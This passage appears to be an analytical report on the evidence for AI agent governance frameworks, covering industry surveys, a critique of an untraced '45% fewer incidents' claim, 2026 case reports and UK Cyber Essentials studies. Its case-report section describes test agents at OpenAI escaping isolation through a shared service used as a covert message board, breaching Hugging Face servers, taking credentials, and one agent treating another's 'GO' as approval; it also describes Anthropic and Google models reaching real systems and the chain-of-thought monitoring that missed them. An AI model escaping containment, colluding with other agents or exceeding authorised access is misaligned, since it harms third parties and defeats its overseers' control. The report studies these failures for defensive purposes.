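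IBM's cost figures measure how severe breaches are, not how many occur. Breaches cost $225,622 less on average at organisations with good identity and access management, which controls who can log in and what they can reach. That is about 4.5% of the average breach cost of $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery notes that the report looks at each factor separately and doesn't establish that any of them caused the savings.

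The study also found that 43% of the organisations, up from 20% the year before, had a security incident involving shadow AI (tools that employees use without approval). Only 29% regularly checked for such tools. No rating scheme can solve this problem by itself, because a company can't put an agent in the right tier if it doesn't know the agent exists. A framework that covers only approved systems could therefore work well for those systems and still leave out a large share of incidents.

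Kroll's survey provides the best case for good governance in general. Among companies with very low "cyber maturity", 89% had an AI-related security incident in two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll concludes that strong security foundations "directly translate" into resilience against AI incidents.

The difference is large, but incidents could also lead to lower maturity ratings. If respondents rated their own companies, those who had just dealt with a serious incident would probably give lower ratings than those who hadn't. Cyber maturity is also much broader than an AI framework, and can include quick software updates, trained staff and a large budget, any of which could reduce incidents. Even among the most mature companies, more than half still had an incident.

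McKinsey's trust survey measures something closer to AI governance. It scores companies on responsible AI, which covers strategy, risk management, data, governance and controls on agents. From 2025 to 2026, the average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale, while the share of companies with an incident stayed at about 8%. Better governance may have offset the risks of growing AI use, or it may have had no effect. Comparing incident rates at high-scoring and low-scoring companies with similar numbers of agents would help to tell which.

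Georgian asked companies which safeguards they had in place. Three-quarters required human approval for some actions, 56% ran AI in isolated environments, 48% limited access by role, and 29% used software that enforces written policies automatically. Only 6%, or about 15 companies, had no safeguards, which is too few for a reliable comparison with the rest. Georgian also states that it doesn't imply any causal link between safeguards and incidents. The answers can't show whether scaled controls work better than uniform ones, because a company that requires approval only for deleting databases and one that requires it for every email would both have ticked "human approval gates".

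### The claim of 45% fewer incidents

A more specific claim has spread online that companies with mature AI governance have 45% fewer incidents. The earliest traceable version is in Varun Kumar's *AI Security Statistics 2026*, an article for the training company Practical DevSecOps. The article says that enterprises with mature AI governance programmes "report 45% fewer security incidents" and resolve breaches 70 days faster. Its table attributes the 45% to McKinsey and the 70 days to IBM.

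The article doesn't specify which year's McKinsey survey it used, how many companies took part, what "mature" means or what counted as an incident. Its text refers to security incidents in general, while its table refers to AI-related ones. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the 45% comes from comparing the number of incidents, the share of companies with at least one, or something else.

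McKinsey's surveys don't support the 45% figure. The nearest result is in *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, where 22% of companies that had invested in responsible AI named fewer AI incidents as a benefit. That percentage reflects companies' own impressions of what the investment achieved and doesn't measure how much incidents fell. The 45% figure doesn't appear in McKinsey's 2026 trust survey either.

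McKinsey's main AI survey for 2025, the latest when Kumar's article appeared, found the opposite pattern. IT Brief UK quotes McKinsey's Alexander Sukharevsky as saying "AI high performers" were more likely than others to report negative consequences from AI. These companies get the most financial value from AI, so they aren't necessarily the best governed. But McKinsey's results make it harder to see where a 45% reduction could have come from.

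Other figures in Kumar's article need checking too. It forecasts that the AI security market will grow from $24.3 billion in 2024 to $133.8 billion in 2030, at 21.9% a year, but growth between those two amounts would be about 33% a year. The error suggests that nobody checked the numbers carefully, though it doesn't disprove the claim about governance.

Shadow AI Watch, a website on unapproved AI use, repeated the 45% figure and dated Kumar's article to 8 March 2026. It left out the credit to McKinsey and cited the article as a compilation of data from several organisations. It said the reduction "reflects a specific set of operational capabilities", including an inventory of AI systems, a dedicated governance team and monitoring. Kumar's article doesn't link the 45% to any such capabilities. Readers of Shadow AI Watch could easily think that a study had measured the effect of these practices.

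Consulting firms have published similar figures. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 executives by the consulting and accounting firm EY, companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks. This figure comes from a traceable survey, but "risks" are not incidents, and 99% of the companies reported some financial loss from AI-related risks. EY also links real-time monitoring and oversight committees to far fewer risks. Gartner's *Identifying "Unknown Unknowns"*, which promotes the research firm's services, advertises "40% fewer AI ethics incidents" in a governed organisation.

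Even if someone found a proper survey behind the 45% figure, it would only show that companies with mature governance report fewer incidents. To show that governance caused the difference, researchers would have to rule out differences in company size, AI use and incident detection, each of which can be large enough to create or hide a 45% gap.

### Why better-governed companies may report more incidents

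A company that keeps logs and trains its staff to report problems will discover incidents that others miss. Suppose one company adopts a framework that cuts its incidents from 20 a year to 10, and it detects 8 of those 10 through its new logs. A similar company without a framework has 20 incidents but notices 5. In a survey, the first company would report 60% more incidents than the second, although it had half as many.

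The same companies may also be more critical of their own security. In Georgian's survey, 67% of the companies furthest ahead with AI thought their use of it had outpaced their security, compared with 45% of a less advanced group, the "Walkers". Yet 73% of the leaders considered security from an early stage of development, compared with 56% of the Walkers. The leaders may have been more worried because they had seen more go wrong or knew better what to look for.

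Organisations with more complete AI policies also tend to use AI more. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) describes an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals, conducted with Google Cloud in summer 2025. Early adoption of agents was most common at organisations with comprehensive policies (46%), followed by those with partial guidelines (25%) and those still developing their policies (12%). The share that had tested AI for security work followed the same order, at 70%, 43% and 39%.

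The published results cover adoption, testing and training, not incidents, but they show how misleading a simple comparison of incident rates could be. About 46% of organisations with comprehensive policies have agents, compared with 12% of those still writing their policies. Suppose 10% of organisations with agents have an agent incident each year, whatever their policies. Then 4.6% of all organisations in the first group would have one, compared with 1.2% in the second, and comprehensive policies would seem to make incidents almost four times as common. Even if those policies halved the risk, the first group's rate would be 2.3%, nearly twice the second's.

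AI use can also make governance look better than it is. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 30% of organisations not yet using AI were already working on AI governance. An organisation with a policy and no AI will have no AI incidents, so including many such organisations in a survey would make the policy appear to prevent incidents that could not have happened. To avoid both errors, a survey has to compare companies with similar numbers of agents doing similar work.

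Company size affects the results because most surveys record whether a company had at least one incident. If each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, a company with 10 agents has about a 10% chance of at least one, while a company with 100 agents has a 63% chance. If the larger company adopts a framework that halves each agent's risk, its chance falls to 39%, which is still about four times that of the smaller company with no framework.

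This problem arises in practice because large companies are deploying agents faster than smaller ones and can usually afford more formal governance. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people, 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 22% at smaller companies.

The kind of work AI is used for also matters. Sukharevsky attributed the problems at McKinsey's high performers to their ambition, since they tend to use AI for critical tasks that need close monitoring. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* reports 109 high performers in the 2025 survey and 1,884 other respondents, so the estimate for high performers is less precise. In the 2026 survey, high performers were also more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI. Analysts who don't account for the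 kind of work could wrongly attribute the problems to these efforts.

Most of these surveys come from organisations that sell something related to the results. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products, and its report links all three to less expensive breaches. Google paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions. The press release describes governance as the strongest predictor of AI "readiness" and counts the adoption of agents, which Google sells, as a sign of readiness. Findings of high incident rates and large benefits from governance both help security companies and consultants sell their products and services.

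Sponsors can influence a survey without making up data, by choosing whom to ask, how broadly to define an incident and which result to put in the headline. Kroll's press release emphasises that incidents are less common at mature companies, while the article on Jamf's survey emphasises that they are more common at companies that use AI deeply. Both findings could be true, and one company could belong to both groups if it had excellent security and used AI in every department.

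## Case reports from 2026

A case report follows one incident from start to finish, so it can explain which control was missing or why an existing one failed. Surveys can record that a company had an incident, but they rarely include these details. The most detailed reports of 2026 describe incidents in which AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

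### Ten incidents in fifty days

The Cloud Security Alliance reviewed ten incidents from the fifty days after it published its framework for agents. It concluded that the framework's controls would probably have prevented or mitigated all ten.

The alliance was assessing its own work. Its reviewers already knew how each incident had happened, so they could look for the control that would have blocked it. "Prevented or mitigated" is also an easy standard to meet, since even a log that helps a company find the damage sooner could count as mitigation.

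The review had no comparison cases in which the controls were present. If 90% of all agents ran without an approval step and approval steps had no effect, about nine in ten incidents would still involve an agent without one. In a set of ten incidents, there would be a 35% chance that all ten did.

A framework with a long list of controls will contain something for almost any failure, but its tiers only work if they assign each agent the controls it needs. A better test would have somebody rate each agent without knowing what it later did, then check whether the controls for that rating would have been enough to prevent the failure. If a low-rated agent destroyed a database that had no backup because only the higher tiers require one, the incident would count against the framework.

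The alliance conceded that its framework had gaps. One is that an agent's effective autonomy can rise above the level its owner assigned, for example when the employee responsible approves everything without reading it. An agent's scope of action can also grow beyond what its owner assigned, as OpenAI discovered in July.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The simulation by Ozer and colleagues was prompted by an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never planned to release. The agents worked without human approval, but they were supposed to be able to do very little. Each ran on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and most were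 not meant to contact the others.

The agents got around these limits through a shared internal service for installing software. They used it as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites an outside investigation that found around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack.

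In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The company had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity, but the test programme continued |
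| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken over | Rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet | Had just restarted its security tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

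More alerts might not have helped, because OpenAI's monitoring had already produced a useful one on 27 June. The staff who investigated it traced the activity to the security test and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but they let the test continue. In July, the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the messages were. Their repairs wiped the message board as a side effect, and the agents built another within days.

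How OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using forbidden strategies on hard tasks. A security team that finds a vulnerability in a server will naturally fix it, but working out why hundreds of agents had been looking for vulnerabilities is a different job, and at OpenAI it involved different specialists.

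Delay mattered even on the last day. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had begun using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, and responders didn't start shutting down the tests until 17:37. Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the agents before they reached the secrets, provided that somebody had classed the alert as that severe.

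### What made some agents more dangerous than others

OpenAI kept records of agents that behaved well in the same test, so it could compare them with those that didn't. This comparison isn't possible with public incident databases.

Agents were much more likely to discuss difficult tasks on the message board. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

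Most risk ratings cover whether a person approves an agent's actions, but seldom how long the agent can keep trying or whether its task is possible. IMDA's framework includes task complexity, which is close to the second factor, but a simple task can also be impossible. In May, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it had no way to open. It spent a long time looking for another route and eventually tried to attack the shared service. A company could give its agents an acceptable way to give up, which OpenAI is now training its models to use.

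Another weakness was that one agent could accept another's approval. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. An approval step therefore needs a channel that other agents can't write to. Other agents on the board refused to take part, and some called the activity unethical, so the model's training had some effect. But hundreds of agents were running at once, and the attack went ahead without those that refused.

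### Whether the companies' safety frameworks covered the tests

The largest AI developers have their own safety frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These tie safeguards mainly to a model's capabilities. Each company tests its new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

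Capability is different from autonomy and scope of action. The same model gets the same capability rating whether it drafts an email for a person to check or works alone for days with a full set of hacking tools. A framework built around release also leaves a gap during testing, because the company has to run the most dangerous tests before it has the results it needs to decide which safeguards the model requires.

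OpenAI also switched off some safeguards on purpose. It had a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking requests, because the filter would have made its models seem less capable than they were. That reason doesn't apply to software that only monitors models, which would not have distorted the results. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. It didn't run this software on the tests that led to the breach.

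OpenAI attributes this to not having extended safeguards to all internal tests, which suggests a gap in coverage more than a broken rule. A company can comply fully with a framework and still have a serious incident if the framework leaves out the activity that causes it. OpenAI did have a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but it acknowledges weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety more generally.

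After the breach, OpenAI tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. Its models' tendency to attack computers outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ordinary users get. OpenAI compared the same kind of task with and without the safeguards, which is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but it calls some of these experiments preliminary.

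OpenAI also ran its automated check on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The same check missed most unauthorised actions in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, but those actions looked like routine cleanup, which is much harder to recognise as forbidden than breaking into another company's servers.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already had the incident's records when it improved its monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour, so the test has the same hindsight problem as the Cloud Security Alliance's review. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

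### What OpenAI changed

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI halted some aspects of training after the incident. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company also locked away the research model and cut its research computers' access to the internet.

Its new rules raise the minimum level of protection for all research systems and add safeguards, such as two independent layers of network isolation, for riskier work. Braband proposed a similar combination of a uniform baseline and scaling.

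In August OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests that used tools and involved models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra-class models, it required monitoring for every use that involved tools. By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, including those of less capable models. OpenAI had in effect replaced part of a scaled control with a uniform one, probably because software can monitor many agents at a cost the company can afford.

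These changes make sense as responses to the breach, but it's too early to know whether they reduced incidents. The closer monitoring may also increase the number of incidents recorded.

### The tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's and Google's agents didn't have to break out of their test environments, because these were connected to the internet by mistake. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three companies' incidents, using their public statements and news reports.

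Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It had told Claude models that they were in an offline simulation, but an outside company's misconfigured environment gave them access to real systems. Anthropic had also switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, as OpenAI had. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and a model that found the real one treated it as part of the exercise. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, where it could have affected people outside the test.

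Anthropic identified two faults in its models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. The company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal tests. It then added software that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, stronger isolation for risky tests, pre-test checks of the environment and checks that each task is solvable.

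In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had missed it at first because its initial review left out some test sessions. Anthropic notified those affected and asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

Google's case became public the same month. In May, the security company Irregular was testing Gemini in an environment that was supposed to be closed, and the model got into the systems of three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public places in the other two. Google said Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. This case has less public evidence than those of the other companies, since Raftari found no technical report from Google.

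At both companies, a risk rating based on the planned environment would have been wrong from the start. An assessor who believed an agent had no internet access would have scored it low on scope of action and perhaps on impact. Testing the connection before each run would have caught the mistake. This test is easy enough to require for agents in every tier, so these cases support a strong uniform baseline at least as much as they support scaling.

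This evidence doesn't show whether either company followed its own safety framework. Both incidents began with a contractor's configuration, while the frameworks mainly concern the capabilities of the companies' models, and measuring those capabilities doesn't reveal whether a contractor has set up its systems correctly.

### Cases where a control worked

Companies seldom publicise controls that worked, or even incidents that did little harm. Google reportedly didn't disclose Gemini's actions at first because it had concluded that the three organisations had suffered no damage.

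The best examples of successful controls therefore come from reports of failures. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them. Its defences didn't keep the agents out, but they may have limited the damage. The agents' goal was to get test answers rather than to extort money or destroy data, which probably also limited the damage.

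Modal, a cloud company, had a clearer success. OpenAI's agents took over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to the public, but they never got from it into the platform underneath. Modal confirmed that the isolation between the two had held. The isolation didn't stop the agents from using the application as a base to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own controls also stopped some attempts. On 9 July, its network limits blocked one agent from reaching the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. Repairs in early July removed the agents' access, but the agents were back online about a day after testing resumed. A control that stops a human attacker for months may delay a persistent group of agents for only a few hours, so one blocked attempt is weak evidence that the control will hold.

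One of Anthropic's research models ended its attack on its own after recognising that the target was real, and Google says Gemini showed similar restraint. However, Gemini had already entered the three organisations' systems. An independent check of each target's identity could have prevented the incident only if it came before the login.

### The ten American practices

Three US agencies responded in October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published them in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), CyberScoop described the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on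 securing the isolated environments used in AI tests.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
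| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Many details of the guidance closely match the summer's failures. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security, and to restrict network access to an approved list where possible. The seventh practice, on restarting, describes what went wrong in early July, when OpenAI resumed its tests before it understood how its agents had been cooperating. Because the agencies wrote the guidance after these incidents, we can't judge from the close match how well it will work in the next one.

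The practices are scaled mainly by audience. The agencies wrote them for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision, although others that use such agents can apply them too. The agencies do not divide that group into tiers. Some practices may depend on how severe an incident is, but the agencies leave a common severity score to future work.

The agencies' definition of an incident is also narrower than the one used so far. It covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that no one, not even an attacker, instructed the agent to take. The deletion of a customer's database by Replit's agent would probably count, but a theft of refunds through prompt injection would not, because they treat the attacker's hidden text as an instruction. A company could therefore report fewer incidents under this definition simply because most of its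 problems came from attackers.

The document also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It advises companies to set criteria for recognising them. If companies also published their near-misses, researchers would have many more records of controls that worked.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend that companies coordinate with affected parties after an incident and create channels for outsiders to report one. But it is written mainly for the companies running the agents, and its practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist on any of them.

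Hugging Face's experience supports the objection. It had to detect the attack, contain it and report it to the police without knowing where it came from. OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face until three days later that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible. A channel for victims' reports is of limited use when the victim doesn't know whom to contact, so faster detection by the company running the agents would probably have helped Hugging Face more.

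### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Union has powers that the American agencies' guidance does not provide. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

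Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal tests. If they are right, the law has much the same gap as a safety framework built around a model's release. If the Commission investigates, it could settle which rules applied to these tests and whether anyone broke them. The companies' own reports leave both questions open.

### What a case report can establish

One well-documented failure can prove that a control can fail in a particular way. OpenAI's report shows that agents can repurpose an ordinary shared service to communicate, and that staff can decide to carry on despite receiving a correct warning. Other companies can look for the same weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

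The evidence about causes is weaker, because the companies involved wrote most of it. OpenAI had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. But Jackson and Ford criticise the investigation's limits, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

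Anthropic's review comes closest to giving an incident rate. It found three incidents in 141,006 test sessions, or about one in every 47,000. The true rate could be higher, since a fourth incident occurred in sessions the review had left out. The rate could also be much higher among sessions where the environment was not properly sealed, because the total includes properly sealed sessions, in which an agent had little chance of causing this kind of incident.

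An accurate rate for Anthropic would still be weak evidence about its safety framework without a comparable rate from elsewhere. OpenAI and Google ran different tests on different models, and neither figure would apply to a retailer whose agent pays refunds with its safeguards on.

Raftari proposes to test the lessons in a laboratory instead. Agents would work in a simulated company with no route to real systems, first with ordinary isolation and logging, and then with extra layers such as enforced limits on targets and an automatic stop after repeated failures. Some tasks would be impossible, and in some environments the agents would be told there was no internet connection when there was one. Raftari says it would count against the proposal if conventional controls performed equally well at lower cost.

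## Evidence from older cybersecurity schemes

Frameworks for AI agents are too new to have a long record. Some general cybersecurity schemes have existed for a decade or more, so insurers and researchers have had time to compare organisations that follow them with those that don't.

### Five controls for every organisation

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. A certified organisation needs five controls:

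- **Firewalls** block unwanted connections.
- **Secure configuration** includes changing default passwords and removing services nobody needs.
- **User access control** limits each account to what its owner needs.
- **Malware protection** stops harmful software from running.
- **Security update management** means installing fixes for known flaws.

In *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, deputy director Chris Ensor says the scheme's five controls came from investigations of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of the controls would have stopped them. Outside experts suggested many more, but the designers kept to five, partly because each addition would have made certification harder and more expensive.

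At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both levels require the same baseline controls of every organisation, whatever its work.

Certified organisations are not typical. About 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), by the government's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that the scheme had certified 31% of large private businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The most common main reason for joining was that government contracts required it.

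### Where the 99% figure comes from

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) reports the first test of the scheme, carried out with government funding. The researchers picked 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They then interviewed four small and medium-sized businesses, modelled their networks on paper, and judged whether the five controls would protect each network against each flaw. They concluded that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws on these networks.

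That figure includes flaws that the controls only partly mitigated, and it totals the results across all four networks. Such, Ciholas and colleagues counted each flaw once in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article based on the same test.

| Flaws counted | Fully mitigated | Partly mitigated | Not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 131 (65.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| The 137 that affected at least one of the businesses | 95 (69.3%) | 40 (29.2%) | 2 (1.5%) |

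For nearly all the partly mitigated flaws, a business had to wait for the software's maker to release an update, and attackers could still exploit the flaw until then. The researchers also assumed that businesses would install updates promptly and follow the scheme's rules almost perfectly.

The share of flaws that controls mitigate can also differ from the share of attacks they stop. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, point out that attackers choose the flaws that give them the most for their effort, and that only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. If attackers used only 10 of the 200 flaws, and 6 of those had no update yet, the controls would fully block only 4 of the 10, even though they at least partly mitigate 96% of the whole list.

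### Breaches that the controls might have stopped

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from real breaches instead. A security company gave them 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of those, they diagrammed the attacker's steps and marked where a control could have stopped the attack.

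The five controls would have been enough by themselves in 17 of the 45 cases across the whole first phase of the attack, and in 25 cases across only the earliest steps of that phase. Most of the other cases also needed measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or logging and monitoring. These judgements were made in hindsight, as were those in the Cloud Security Alliance's review of ten AI incidents, but "enough by themselves" is a much stricter test than the review's "prevented or mitigated".

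The two studies differ on which control matters most. Updates contributed more than any other control in the test by Such and colleagues, but in the other study they were relevant to only 19 of the 45 breaches, compared with 39 each for firewalls and secure configuration. The studies' starting points probably explain much of the difference. Such and colleagues started from a list of software flaws, which favours updates, whereas many real breaches begin with a deceptive email. Collections of AI failures also vary with their source, as prompt injection dominates the attacks that researchers demonstrate but is rare among reported cases of harm.

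Certification also failed to protect the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, which held Cyber Essentials Plus when it was attacked in December 2020, probably through a phishing email. The agency was still recovering two years later. *Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023), a master's dissertation prompted partly by this case, concludes that neither level of the scheme gives reliable independent assurance, and includes worked examples of how an organisation could pass each level without implementing the controls. One breach doesn't show that the scheme fails often, but it is a reason to assess the effect of the controls separately from that of the certificate.

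### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

Supporters of Cyber Essentials now rely mostly on an insurance figure. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an NCSC article by Anne W, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The data came from the provider of the free insurance available to certified organisations.

Claims are better evidence than opinions, because a company normally has to suffer a loss before it claims. But neither Anne W nor the NCSC's brochure gives the number of policies or claims, states the period they cover, or indicates that anyone adjusted for company size, sector or the choice to certify. DSIT gives slightly more detail about an earlier figure of 80%, from 2022 claims, and describes the comparison group as organisations with the same policy but no certificate. If the 92% uses the same comparison, the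 two groups at least have the same insurance terms.

Other differences could still explain part of the gap. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page that the free policy is only for UK organisations with an annual turnover below £20 million that have certified the whole organisation and opted in. If the comparison group includes bigger companies, it will have more claims for that reason alone. One study that Woods and Seymour reviewed found that revenue was the most important predictor of a claim.

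How companies get the insurance can also affect claim rates. A company that buys a policy may be expecting trouble, while one that receives cover free with a certificate may forget that it is insured. Both would make claims less common among certified organisations than among other policyholders, even if certification prevented no incidents.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations are 12.5 times as likely to make a claim. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, the strongest single control was associated with a 5.58-fold difference. Five controls together could do better than one, but some of the gap probably arises because organisations that get certified differ from those that don't.

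The 92% reduction could also rest on very few claims. The insurer At-Bay found a claims frequency of 0.12% in a study of its customers' email systems. At that rate, 10,000 organisations would make 12 claims, and a 92% reduction would leave about one. One more claim would lower the reduction to about 83%.

Officials have presented the figure much more confidently than this. As cyber security minister, Clark cited it in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme improves security. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* put it under the words "92% More resilient". The insurer could test the claim properly by comparing certified and uncertified customers of the same size and sector, or by tracking customers before and after they certify.

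The wealth management company St James's Place asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and its head of cyber security reports about 80% fewer incidents. Because the request went to the whole network, the drop is less likely to be explained by careful businesses choosing to certify. However, the NCSC's brochure gives no incident counts and doesn't compare the network with a similar one that didn't certify, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

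### What users believe

DSIT's 2024 evaluation mostly measures opinions. It surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never certified. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

The evaluation didn't measure how many attacks succeeded, because attacks can be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. The confidence figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because organisations that had never certified were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as those that had, which DSIT attributes to overconfidence. Only 8% of users said they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, while 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

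Users also thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, the certificate may add little, however well the controls work. DSIT suspects overconfidence here too, because some users said in interviews that certification had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. And 76% of users had taken precautions beyond the five controls, which may explain part of any fall in claims.

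### Which controls go with fewer incidents

The review by Woods and Seymour is the best starting point for evidence on individual controls. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that linked controls to outcomes at real organisations exposed to real attackers. Some of the studies used insurance claims. Others used outside scans of companies' networks, which are accurate but cover only internet-facing systems, or questionnaires, which cover internal controls but depend on honest and well-informed answers.

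| Control | Findings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the attack surface, meaning the number of ways in | Companies without such "hardening" were 5.58 times as likely to claim | Strongest and most consistent |
| Installing updates quickly | One unresolved critical flaw went with a 33% higher chance of a claim, and unsupported software with a 3.69-fold difference | Second strongest |
| Limiting powerful accounts | A 2.92-fold difference in claims, but a more moderate effect on the cost of breaches | Two studies |
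| Monitoring | A 2.23-fold difference in claims for monitoring of individual devices | Questionnaires only |
| Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login | A 99% lower risk for individual accounts, but only a 1.44-fold difference in companies' claims | Positive but very uneven |

The last row is probably the most useful for judging AI controls. Multi-factor authentication almost eliminated break-ins in a study of Microsoft accounts, but it had the weakest effect of 11 controls in Marsh's study of companies. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies introduce it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. If inconsistent introduction is the reason, an access limit that stops nearly every attack on a test agent could also do much less in a company with hundreds of agents and a few forgotten credentials.

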